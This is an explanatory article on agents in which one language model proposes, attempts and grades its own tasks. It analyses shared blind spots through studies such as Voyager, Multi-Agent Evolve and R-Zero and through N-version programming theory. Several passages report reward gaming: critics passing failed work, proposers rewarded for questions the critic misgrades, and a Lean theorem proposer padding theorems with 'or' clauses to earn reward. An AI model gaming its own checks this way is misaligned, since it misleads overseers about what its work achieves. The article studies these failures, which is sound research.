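# Shared blind spots when one language model proposes, performs and grades its own tasks

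## How one model comes to set, attempt and grade its own tasks

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that acts on the model's output. For example, the software runs code the model writes and returns the result to the model as text. Most agents get their tasks from people, but some invent their own tasks, attempt them, decide whether the attempts succeeded and keep what worked. Often a single model does all of this. Developers build such systems so that an agent can keep improving without a person to set and grade its tasks.

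The model plays three roles. The proposer invents the next task, the executor attempts it, and the critic decides whether the attempt succeeded. (Some papers call the executor a solver, and the critic a judge or verifier.) If the model holds a false belief, it can affect all three roles, and the critic can then mark failed work as a success, which is called a false pass. When the critic misses an error for the same reason the executor made it, the two roles have a shared blind spot.

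### Voyager's loop

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft without anyone setting its goals. Minecraft suits this purpose because it has no fixed ending, and players can gather materials, craft better tools from them and fight monsters in whatever order they like. Voyager ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted only text, and current models are far stronger. Its loop is still the clearest place to start because the paper includes the algorithm and the full prompts.

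A prompt is the text the software sends to the model to get an answer, and the context is everything the model has available when it produces that answer. Voyager's proposer, executor and critic are three different prompts, each sent to GPT-4 separately.

The proposer's prompt describes in text what the agent carries and wears, which blocks and creatures are near, its health, hunger and position, and which tasks it has completed or failed. It also sets the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible. GPT-4 replies with one short task, such as mining three logs or killing a zombie. The prompt rules out most building, placing and planting tasks because confirming them would require seeing the screen. GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model, adds some general advice on how to do the task.

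Next, the executor's prompt supplies the task, the advice, the agent's state and up to five stored programs that look relevant. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program, and the software runs it in the game. The game returns feedback on progress and obstacles, for instance that an iron chestplate needs seven more iron ingots. The code interpreter reports errors, such as a call for an item that does not exist.

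GPT-4 then acts as the critic. Its prompt contains the task, the advice and the agent's state after the program has run, but not the program itself. It returns a line of reasoning, a true-or-false verdict and, after a failure, a critique that suggests what to do differently.

If the verdict is true, Voyager adds the program to its skill library, a store of programs that the agent has judged successful and reuses later. It files each program under a short description so that it can retrieve the program for similar tasks and call it from new programs. If the verdict is false, the executor rewrites the program using the feedback, the errors and the critique. After four rounds without a pass, Voyager lists the task as failed and the proposer picks another, though it may return to the failed task later.

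Voyager stores everything it learns in that library. It never changes GPT-4's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to a prompt. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a skill, which is a procedure that an agent can run again, from a plan, which an agent typically uses once, and from a memory of what happened.

### Why the model does the grading

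Wang and colleagues introduced the critic to replace "manually coding success checkers for each new task". A programmer can write a test for owning three logs and, with enough effort, for a hundred similar tasks, but an open-ended proposer will still generate tasks that nobody wrote a test for.

Instead of relying on a model's verdict, a system can use an outside check, which is evidence of success that does not come from the model, such as the result of running a program, a test written by a person or a known answer. In Minecraft, one easy outside check is whether the program ran without an error. The Voyager team's version of AutoGPT, a popular agent they ran for comparison, counted a subgoal as complete once its code passed this check. But a program can search for a tree, find none and still finish without an error. The team let people judge results that GPT-4 could not assess from the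 written description of the game, such as the shape of a house.

In the experiments, removing the critic reduced the number of different items the agent discovered by 73%, a bigger loss than from removing any other kind of feedback. The complete system found 63 items within 160 prompting iterations. These counts come from what the agent actually obtained in the game, so this measure of the critic's usefulness doesn't depend on the critic's own judgments.

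The 73% measures the effect of having a stop signal and some advice, not how often the critic's verdicts were right. It comes from an ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes). Without a critic, the agent had no signal that a task was finished, so the team had it use all four rounds on every task, including any it had completed on the first try. The executor also lost the written critiques. A critic with a fair number of wrong verdicts might therefore have produced much of the same gain.

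The critic made mistakes. In the one the paper describes, it did not recognise spider string, which spiders drop when they die, as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. A false failure like this wastes some rounds and may lose a working program. A false pass adds a faulty program to the library, where later programs can build on it.

Voyager's critic decides which skills are stored, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports how often it passed failed work. The appendix does report how well the agent finds stored skills. Over 309 samples, the right skill was among the top five 96.5% of the time.

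### What the game settles and what the model settles

Ground truth is the actual state of affairs that a verdict is supposed to match. In Voyager, the game supplies much of it. The inventory shows what the agent has, such as one piece of rotten flesh, regardless of what GPT-4 learned in training. The game also enforces its own rules. GPT-4 tended to use cobblestone as furnace fuel, which Minecraft does not accept, however confident the model is. When the proposer set the task of making a copper sword, no program could produce one because the game did not include that item at the time.

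The model uses those facts to reach a verdict. The game doesn't determine what the task means, what would count as evidence that it is done, or whether the evidence at hand is enough, so the model has to decide all three.

The critic's prompt shows how far a verdict can go beyond the facts the critic is given. It includes worked examples of judging, written by the Voyager team. In one, the task is to kill a zombie, the inventory contains rotten flesh, which zombies drop, and the model answer is "success". But the critic receives only the final inventory, so an agent still carrying rotten flesh from an earlier fight would present the same evidence without killing another zombie. Another example treats every eating task as complete if the hunger reading is 20, the maximum, but an agent that was full before it started would have the same reading. The paper records no case in which these shortcuts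 failed, and they may well be right most of the time. If one did fail, the facts given to the critic would still be true, but its inference from them would be wrong, and the game does not correct inferences.

The three roles are also less separate than their prompts suggest. The critic does not receive the executor's code, so it cannot simply accept the reasoning behind that code. But both prompts contain the same advice from GPT-3.5, so a mistake in that advice can affect both the attempt and the verdict. The executor's prompt also states that the completeness check relies on the final inventory. The executor and critic use the same GPT-4 weights, so any wrong idea about Minecraft acquired in training is available to both.

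Voyager's library still had some value. The team cleared the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four tasks it had not seen before, such as making a diamond pickaxe. With its library, it completed all four tasks in all three runs. Without the library, it still completed most of them but took longer, needing 36 prompting iterations for the pickaxe instead of 19. So a useful share of what the critic approved did work, though four tasks cannot show how much of the rest did not.

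### The pattern since Voyager

The loop is still in use, with a newer model than the one it was built on. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) applied it to robot arms, citing Voyager as a forerunner. Their system, RATs, spends a practice period inventing tasks such as lifting a tissue box, writing control code for them, running the code in a simulator, checking the result and storing what worked. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro runs the practice.

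RATs uses outside checks more than Voyager did. Where the simulator can evaluate a condition, such as whether the butter is on the plate, RATs uses the simulator's result. Otherwise, it uses a custom check or a model's judgment of images. New skills start on probation and become "verified" only after at least three uses with a success rate of at least 50%. Even so, Zhang and colleagues list heavy reliance on model verification among their limitations. The simulator's checks are also limited because an agent in the system writes the conditions.

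The researchers then tested the stored skills on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of robot tasks that RATs had not invented. An existing agent succeeded on 23.2% of trials without the skills and 32.3% with them. With skills from practice on randomly chosen tasks, it succeeded on only 24.7%. As with Voyager, the evidence of learning comes from tasks the system didn't set and scores it didn't assign.

SkillHarness (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is an agent that operates a computer. It looks for gaps in its own skill library and proposes practice goals to fill them. The planner that chooses each step also marks the task as complete.

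Other developers use the verdicts to train the model itself. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team built a game-playing agent from a small Gemini model and used Gemini both to set its tasks and to score videos of its attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 as the pass mark. They had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of recordings. The team then trained the agent on the scored attempts. Much as with Voyager, they used a model as the grader because they wanted a method for open 3D worlds where neither internal game data nor a hand-made scoring rule would be available. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) goes further by training one shared model as proposer, solver and judge at the same time. Errors that training puts into the weights are much harder to find than a bad program in a skill library, which a person can read and delete.

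SIMA 2 also shows why the source of a score matters. On a fixed set of tasks in the survival game ASKA, the agent at first passed fewer than a quarter and, after repeated training, reached the pass mark on every one. The same Gemini grader scored both the training attempts and these results, so the rise alone could reflect better play, play that better suits the grader, or both. The SIMA Team also had evidence that did not depend on the grader. After a fuller version of the training, in which Gemini also chose the tasks, they instructed the agent by hand through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than the untrained version, eventually building a shelter within an hour.

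Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, a benchmark for robot agents that practise on their own, warn that even an externally measured success rate can rise through luck or more attempts. A self-graded rate also includes the critic's errors. How well it reflects what the agent has learned depends on how often the critic passes failed work, and on whether the critic tends to miss the kinds of mistakes the executor makes. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of agents that write programs for robots and laboratories, found no study that follows a whole loop of this kind and counts how many accepted programs later fail an independent check. The available evidence comes from measurements of the separate parts.

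## The arithmetic of shared errors

Three rates determine how much of the work an agent keeps is wrong: how often the executor fails (f), how often the critic approves good work (g) and how often it approves failed work (b). Out of all attempts, a share f × b fail and still get through, while a share (1 − f) × g succeed and get through. So

share of accepted work that is wrong = f·b / (f·b + (1 − f)·g)

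Suppose the executor fails on 300 of 1,000 tasks, and the critic accepts 95% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones. The critic then accepts 665 successful attempts and 60 failed ones, so about 8% of the attempts it accepts are failures.

This critic gives the right verdict 90.5% of the time, but critics with that accuracy can differ in how much failed work they accept. A stricter critic that rejected all the failed work and 14% of the good work would be just as accurate, and none of the work it accepted would be wrong. A more lenient critic that approved all the good work and 32% of the failed work would also be right 90.5% of the time, but 12% of the work it accepted would be wrong. Accuracy also depends on the executor. If the executor fails on only one task in ten, a critic that approves everything is 90% accurate, even though its approval gives no information about whether a particular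 task succeeded.

### When the critic shares the mistake

Now suppose that half of the 300 failures come from a false belief that the critic also holds, and that it accepts 90% of those. Its acceptance rates for the other failures and the good work stay the same. It now accepts 165 failed attempts instead of 60, and about 20% of the work it accepts is wrong.

One natural remedy is to ask the critic again and accept only work it approves every time. The table assumes that the critic repeats its verdict on failures that come from the shared belief, and that its other votes are independent.

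| Per 1,000 tasks | Good work accepted | Failed work accepted | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared belief, one vote | 665 | 60 | 8.3% |
| No shared belief, two votes | 632 | 12 | 1.9% |
| Half of failures shared, one vote | 665 | 165 | 19.9% |
| Half of failures shared, two votes | 632 | 141 | 18.2% |
| Half of failures shared, three votes | 600 | 136 | 18.5% |

Another vote removes most of the errors when the shared belief is absent but barely helps when it is present. In that case, a third vote makes the result slightly worse because it rejects good work and leaves the shared errors in place.

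Exact repetition is a pessimistic assumption. If the critic instead made a fresh decision each time, with a 90% chance of approving each shared error, two votes would leave about 17% of accepted work wrong. A calculation that used only the critic's average approval rate for failed work, 55%, and treated the votes as independent would give 13%. That estimate is too low because some failures are much harder to catch than others.

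### Why separate attempts fail together

The theory behind this gap comes from N-version programming, a method for making critical software more reliable. Several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and the system runs every version and uses the majority answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that separate work is not enough to make the versions fail independently, as the method's proponents had hoped it would be.

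They defined θ(x) as the chance that a version fails on input x, if we pick the version at random from all those that programmers might write. On any one input, two separately written versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². To find how often both fail in use, we average θ(x)² over the inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs:

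P(both fail) = (E θ)² + Var θ

Here E means the average over inputs. If failures were independent, the probability that both versions fail would be (E θ)². The actual probability is this plus the variance of θ. A variance is never negative, so the versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and exactly as often only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose θ, the chance that a version fails a given task, is 0.8 on a tenth of tasks and 0.1 on the rest. Each version fails 17% of the time, and both fail on 7.3% of tasks, compared with 2.9% if their failures were independent. The versions don't influence each other, but when one fails, the task is more likely to be a hard one, which raises the other's chance of failing from 17% to 43%.

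Adding voters can do harm. On inputs where θ is above one half, most versions are wrong, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that a larger vote makes a wrong majority more likely. The same applies to a critic that approves a shared error 90% of the time. If it votes three times independently and the majority decides, it approves 97% of those errors, while its approval of the other failures falls from 20% to 10%.

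Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own θ, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E θ_A × E θ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If methods A and B each fail 80% of the time on one tenth of tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, and their hard tenths don't overlap, both fail on only 2.4% of tasks, compared with 2.9% if their failures were independent. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini accepted that this could happen but saw no way to justify assuming it for a real system.

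The same algebra applies to a critic, which looks for faults in an existing attempt instead of producing another one. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, replaced θ(x) with the chance that a checking procedure misses a particular fault. Running the same procedure twice misses more faults than independence predicts, unless all faults are equally hard for it to find. If the second procedure is different, the result depends on the covariance. This explains the gap between 13% and 17% in the voting example.

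To apply the formula to an agent, let θ_A(x) be the executor's chance of failing task x, and θ_B(x) the critic's chance of approving a failed attempt at it. Suppose both are 0.8 on the same hard tenth of tasks and 0.1 elsewhere. If we test the critic on one failed attempt per task, it approves 17% of them. But almost half of the executor's own failures fall on the hard tenth, so the critic approves 43% of them. A test on errors from another source can therefore make a critic look much safer than it is, so b has to be measured on the executor's own failures.

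### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment testing whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

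Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set, because a single set could have filtered out the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a trusted reference program. Any discrepancy counted as a failure.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

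About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong with rounded numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

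The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual development process, too little testing and too small a problem. They cited their own experiment at UCLA, in which only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no statistical test of independence in the published UCLA results. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed that experiment, which included one of their critics, also rejected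 independence.

The objection about scale was fair, since the programs were only a few hundred lines long, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. But they had better evidence on independence than their critics, who offered no data showing that a stricter process would have made the failures independent.

Despite correlated failures, voting in the same experiment cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, as Littlewood and colleagues note in their 2001 review.

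In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, they found 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

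The two experiments used the same specification, but the researchers explained the errors differently. Ron and colleagues traced most of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson thought none of the common faults in their experiment came from ambiguity and blamed misunderstandings of geometry and numerical analysis.

Repeated attempts by a single model are closer to the case of one model in several roles. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three prompt styles. When all the programs came from the same model, majority voting achieved less than 30% of the improvement expected if failures were independent. Mixing models helped, but the failures were still far from independent.

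Nogueira and colleagues inspected the code by hand and found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying mistake. This matters for a critic because a shared belief can produce different visible symptoms.

### Four sources of shared error

These experiments compare programs with programs. When one model acts as both executor and critic, four things can make their errors coincide.

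Eckhardt and Lee modelled one source of shared errors, the difficulty of the task. Some tasks are hard for almost anyone, and when Knight and Leveson asked their students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Replacing the critic with another model may not help much with such tasks.

A model's false beliefs cause errors that another model might not make. GPT-4's belief that cobblestone works as furnace fuel is an example. A firm false belief pushes θ close to 1 on every task that depends on it, even tasks that look easy. In the extreme case, the model always fails on the same 17% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest, so two attempts fail together on 17% of tasks and the second adds no information.

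Context seen by both roles, such as the GPT-3.5 advice in Voyager, can link their errors even on a single task. The Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller formulas leave this out because they assume that the two failures are independent on any given input. If a shared hint misleads both roles, the true rate of joint failure is higher than the formulas give. The task's wording is also shared context, so if the proposer writes an ambiguous task, the executor and critic may both misread it in the same way.

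If the critic favours its own model's output, b can rise even when the critic has no false belief about the task. The critic might reject the same attempt if the attempt appeared to come from elsewhere. N-version programming has no equivalent because the voter compares outputs without regard to which program produced them.

A high rate of false passes does not show which source is responsible, and the remedies differ. For example, a new session can remove a misleading hint, but it does not change the model's weights or any false beliefs in them.

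### How little an approval can mean

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses information theory to argue that shared errors limit what a model can learn from checking its own work. One of its results is sound and follows from the three rates. An approval multiplies the odds that the work is good by g/b. If the critic approves at least 99% of failed work, g/b is at most 1/0.99, even if the critic approves all good work. If the executor fails 30% of the time, an approval would then lower the chance that the work is wrong from 30% to 29.8% at best.

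The paper's broader theorem is that a critic can add no more information about correctness than the blind spot itself contains. The proof assumes that once we know the output and the blind spot, the critic's score gives no further information about whether the output is right. But the critic also sees the task. An answer of 7 is right for 3 + 4 and wrong for 3 + 5, and a critic that can do arithmetic will distinguish them even if the model has the same blind spot in both cases. The assumption rules out this ordinary kind of checking, so the theorem does not apply to a critic capable of it.

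The paper extends this theorem to repeated critiques, but the proof has another gap. It assumes that each score is uninformative on its own, but such scores can still be informative together. Suppose one critic reports the result of a coin toss, and another reports the same result if the work is good and the opposite if it is bad. Neither report is useful alone, but comparing them reveals every error.

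The paper also claims that a critic provides evidence as long as it catches some fraction of errors. But a critic that decides by tossing a coin catches half of the errors and also rejects half of the good work, so its approval provides no evidence that the work is good. The paper supports its argument with informal observations but no controlled experiments.

### The proposer decides which tasks occur

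All the averages in these formulas depend on how often each kind of task comes up, which Eckhardt and Lee call the usage distribution. In ordinary software, this distribution depends on the users and the environment, but in an agent that sets its own goals, it depends on the proposer.

In the earlier example, the executor and critic both have a θ of 0.8 on hard tasks and 0.1 on the rest. If the critic approves 95% of good work and a tenth of the tasks are hard, 8.5% of the accepted work is wrong. That figure rises to 23% if the proposer chooses hard tasks 30% of the time, and falls to 1.9% if it chooses them only 1% of the time, even though the model is no better at hard tasks.

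## How the choice of tasks hides the model's mistakes

Besides changing how often hard tasks come up, a proposer can invent a task that is impossible or has no clear answer, or avoid tasks that would expose a false belief. It can also describe success wrongly, so that the critic applies the wrong standard. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on self-improving AI, concludes that the main bottleneck is the reliability of whatever does the evaluating. It also describes a separate problem, "choosing what deserves evaluation at all", which better checking does not solve.

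### Impossible tasks and missing tasks

Voyager's task of crafting a copper sword was impossible, but the game probably limited the waste to four rounds. Feedback from the game also lets the executor correct mistakes in its programs, such as using cobblestone as fuel. Wang and colleagues show another case, in which GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft. The software returned an error message that no such item existed, and GPT-4 rewrote the program to make a wooden axe from acacia planks.

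A critic that only reads text has no such protection. Suppose the proposed task is to write a recipe for a copper sword, and the executor produces a plausible one. Without a game to test the recipe in, the critic can check it only against the model's own information about Minecraft. If that information includes copper swords, the recipe may pass.

Even the game's feedback corrects only the beliefs that a task relies on. The mistake about cobblestone has no effect until a task needs a furnace. Because Voyager's prompt ruled out most building tasks, a false belief about building could last the whole run without causing a failure.

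Taking the choice of tasks away from the model is not an easy fix. In a Voyager experiment that replaced the proposer's choices with a random order of tasks, the agent discovered 93% fewer items, partly because many tasks came up before it could do them.

### A reward that depends on the critic

In Voyager, people wrote the instruction to avoid certain tasks. When a system trains its proposer, the reward can also lead the proposer to avoid certain tasks, without anyone intending it.

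*Multi-Agent Evolve* uses one small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for all three roles. It trains each role by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earn high rewards.

In each training step, the proposer writes a question, either from scratch or by making an existing question harder. The critic rates the question from 1 to 10 for qualities such as clarity and solvability. The executor then writes five answers, and the critic rates those too, without a reference answer to compare them with. Its instructions say to give no more than 3 to any answer containing a factual error. With the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1,

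proposer's reward = (quality + format + difficulty) / 3

Quality is the critic's rating of the question. Format is 1 if the software can find exactly one question in the proposer's output. Difficulty is 1 minus the critic's average score for the five answers.

Questions with a quality of at least 0.7 enter a pool that the executor practises on. Half of the executor's reward is the critic's score for its answer, and the other half is for correct formatting. The critic's reward depends only on format, so it gets full marks for giving exactly one score in the right place, even if the score is wrong. The team then updates the shared weights using the rewards from all three roles.

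One of the paper's sample answers shows the kind of mistake that could go unnoticed. The task is to find how many colours a map of five regions needs if no two neighbours may share a colour. The executor answers four, citing the theorem that four colours are enough for any map, but three are enough for this one. The paper does not give the critic's score for this answer. If the critic also confused "always enough" with "needed", it might score the answer 0.9.

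The table applies the reward formula to this case and four others. The ratings are made up for illustration, and the format score is 1 throughout.

| What happens | Quality | Average answer score | Difficulty | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executor is wrong and the critic misses it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| The executor is right and the critic agrees | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
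| The executor often fails and the critic notices | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| The executor is right but the critic rejects most answers | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| The question is impossible and the critic notices | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

When the executor answers a question wrongly and the critic shares the mistake, the proposer gets the same reward as for a question the model has mastered. Training compares each reward with the average for the same role, so if the proposer's average is 0.75, both kinds of question fall below it and the proposer will tend to write fewer of them. The shared mistake then comes up less often, but the critic still approves it when it does. The benefit is that the executor is rewarded less often for the wrong answer, though the mistake stays in the model.

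The question with the highest reward in the table is one the critic grades incorrectly. If the critic rejects good answers, the question looks usefully hard, and the proposer is rewarded for writing more like it.

The proposer can also receive a higher reward for an impossible question than for one with a shared mistake, even when the critic identifies the question as impossible. The 0.7 threshold keeps such a question out of the pool, but the proposer still receives the reward. The team recognised that rewarding difficulty alone could encourage unsolvable or ambiguous questions, and relied on the critic's quality rating to prevent this.

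Two of the paper's examples suggest that those ratings are a weak test of whether a question has an answer. In one, the proposer asks for a 15-by-15 grid of numbers that meets a long list of conditions, including that every row and column add up to a prime number. The critic writes that it is hard to tell whether a solution exists, then calls the puzzle feasible and gives it 4 out of 10. That score is low enough to exclude the puzzle, but the critic never established whether it has a solution.

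The other example received a high score. It asks which of four salt-water gargles is best if the mixture must have a neutral pH and not taste bitter. Two options add baking soda, which makes the water slightly alkaline. The other two add a little sugar and differ mainly in how much, so nothing in the question makes one of them the right answer.

### Better scores, but no test of the critic

Training raised the model's average score on 22 benchmarks from 55.33 to 58.51 when the system started with only 16 questions, all written by the model itself. In another version, the team supplied 967 questions from existing datasets, without their answers, and the proposer started from one of them about half the time. The average then reached 59.87. Ordinary training on the same 967 questions with their answers lowered the average from 55.33 to 53.87.

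These gains were measured independently of the critic's grades for its own model. For most benchmarks, a separate, much larger model compared the answers with known correct ones.

The critic's ratings of questions also helped. Without the 0.7 threshold, the average fell from 59.87 to 56.15, only slightly above where the model started. Most of the loss was on the eight benchmarks that did not resemble the supplied questions, where the average fell from 44.0 to 35.6. (The paper gives 33.1 instead of 35.6, but 35.6 is the average of the eight scores it lists.) On the other 14, the average fell from 69.0 to 67.9.

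However, *Multi-Agent Evolve* does not report how accurately the critic judges questions or answers. The 967 questions came with correct answers, which the team used for the comparison with ordinary training. As a simple test, they could have had the executor answer those questions and counted how many wrong answers the critic passed.

The benchmark results cannot replace that test. When the team stopped training the critic, the average fell from 59.87 to 57.24, but this does not show that training made the critic's verdicts more accurate, since its reward never depended on those verdicts. When they stopped training the executor instead, the average was still 57.79. All three roles share the same weights, so training one can change how the others perform, and the final score can't be used to tell which role caused the improvement.

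### Label accuracy as questions get harder

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the missing measurements. It uses agreement between answers instead of a critic. It trains two copies of one model separately, one as the proposer and the other as the executor. The executor answers each maths question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label that training treats as correct.

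If p is the share of answers that match the label, the proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for questions too similar to others. The reward is highest when half the answers match and zero when all of them do. If the executor gives the same wrong answer ten times because of a firm false belief, the proposer gets no reward for that question. The executor does not train on it either, because the system keeps only questions with three to seven matching answers.

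If a false belief is weaker, so that only six of the ten answers contain the same mistake, the question scores 0.8 before any penalty and the mistake becomes the label.

To check the labels, Huang and colleagues compared them with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds. Label accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%. The questions also got harder, since the executor from the first round answered 59% of the first set correctly but only 47% of the third.

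The drop from 79% to 63% is too large to be due to chance in samples of 200, though the last step, from 69% to 63%, could be. The exact percentages are less certain because the researchers assumed that GPT-4o was always right. A wrong label would count as correct if GPT-4o made the same mistake as the executor, and a correct label would count as an error if only GPT-4o was wrong. Some questions may have had no correct answer, since the researchers note that low agreement often points to an ambiguous or ill-posed question.

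Despite the worsening labels, the 4-billion-parameter model's average maths score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Smaller models peaked earlier. Worse labels are a plausible cause of the decline, but the experiment did not isolate their effect.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran the same method for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in the fourth round and was declining by the ninth. Four signals that developers might watch, including the variety of the generated text and how much the rewards varied, gave no clear warning. The researchers proposed measuring how much new material each round contains by training a small model on one round's data and testing how well it predicts the next round's data. This measure reached zero in the third round, just before accuracy peaked. It could help developers decide when to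 stop training, but it measures novelty, and a new mistake can be as hard to predict as a new correct answer.

Labels do not always become less accurate as tasks get harder. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labelled progressively harder problems from an existing collection over three rounds, and the accuracy of its labels rose. Because the problems already existed, there was no risk of a proposer writing ill-posed ones. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the proposer some human-written examples and mixes human-written tasks with generated ones. It still selects tasks of medium difficulty, so a task on which the model makes the same mistake every time can still look easy.

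*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) used a separate model as the critic but kept the difficulty formula of 1 minus the average score. The executor practices on the tasks whose answers receive the most varied scores, so a task on which the critic approves every answer is unlikely to be chosen, whether the answers are right or wrong.

### When every answer gets a reliable check

Researchers can study the proposer without false passes in mathematical proof, because software can check the proofs. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. They wanted the model to solve a fixed set of 3,323 target problems. For each unsolved problem, the proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem for the executor to practise on.

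The executor makes eight attempts at each practice theorem. If none succeeds, the proposer gets no reward, so it gets none for false theorems. It also gets none for the easiest 30% of theorems in each batch. For the rest, the reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeeded, multiplied by a rating from the Guide, a copy of the same starting model that rates how relevant and clearly stated each theorem is. A difficult theorem with a quality rating of zero therefore gets no reward, though it could if the two parts were added.

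Without the Guide, the proposer earned rewards without helping much, by writing long theorems whose conclusions joined several statements with "or". More than 80% of its theorems eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the target problems, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long as those in the target set. The executor had more solvable theorems to practise on but solved fewer target problems.

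The researchers estimated that with unlimited training the model would solve 65.5% of the targets without the Guide and 67.1% with it, a modest difference. These estimates could shift by about 1.1 percentage points depending on the data used, so the gap alone is weak evidence that the Guide helps. But the version with the Guide was also ahead throughout the actual training run.

Removing both the Guide and the link to unsolved targets did more harm. The proposer still produced many difficult theorems, but the model solved no more targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning and no proposer. Leaving the proposer untrained avoided the drift towards convoluted theorems, but the executor soon mastered the theorems it proposed, and the results were worse than with a trained proposer and no Guide.

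Lean rejected every invalid proof in all these versions, so false passes cannot explain the differences between them. The proposer could still choose unhelpful tasks even when the answers were checked perfectly.

The Guide's success is evidence that a model can help supervise its own proposer, though people also helped the Guide. During a long test run, the researchers read the generated theorems, identified their flaws and changed the Guide's instructions so that it would rate such theorems lower. They also used 2,048 examples made with another model, GPT-4.1 mini, to train the Guide to use the right output format. The experiment does not show that the Guide would have found the flaws without the changed instructions.

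### When the task describes success wrongly

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the theorem as written, but not whether that theorem matches what its author meant. The target problems came from a sample of 5,000 that software had translated into Lean, mostly from ordinary mathematical language. Bailey and colleagues removed about a third of them because GPT-5 mini classified them as impossible to prove due to translation errors. An error that changes a theorem's meaning but leaves it provable can pass this filter, and Lean will then accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

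Lean supplies a fixed rule for what counts as a proof. In most other fields, the proposer would have to define success as well as the task. For a robot, it would need to specify a goal, a simulated environment and a way to score the attempt. For a programming problem, it might write the tests. If the proposer gets the goal wrong, the critic can apply the stated standard correctly and still pass the wrong work.

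Bailey and colleagues are more optimistic, and point out that people learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their own answers imperfectly. The gains in *Multi-Agent Evolve* partly support this view, but do not show whether the model corrected the mistakes that its proposer, executor and critic shared.

Chu and colleagues measured how often an assumed standard was wrong. They trained their critic on pairs of answers, using two rules to decide which answer in each pair was better. One rule ranked the executor's answer above the proposer's, because only the executor had been trained to answer questions. The other ranked an answer assembled from smaller steps above one written in a single attempt. Neither rule depended on the critic's own scores, so training could not simply reinforce them.

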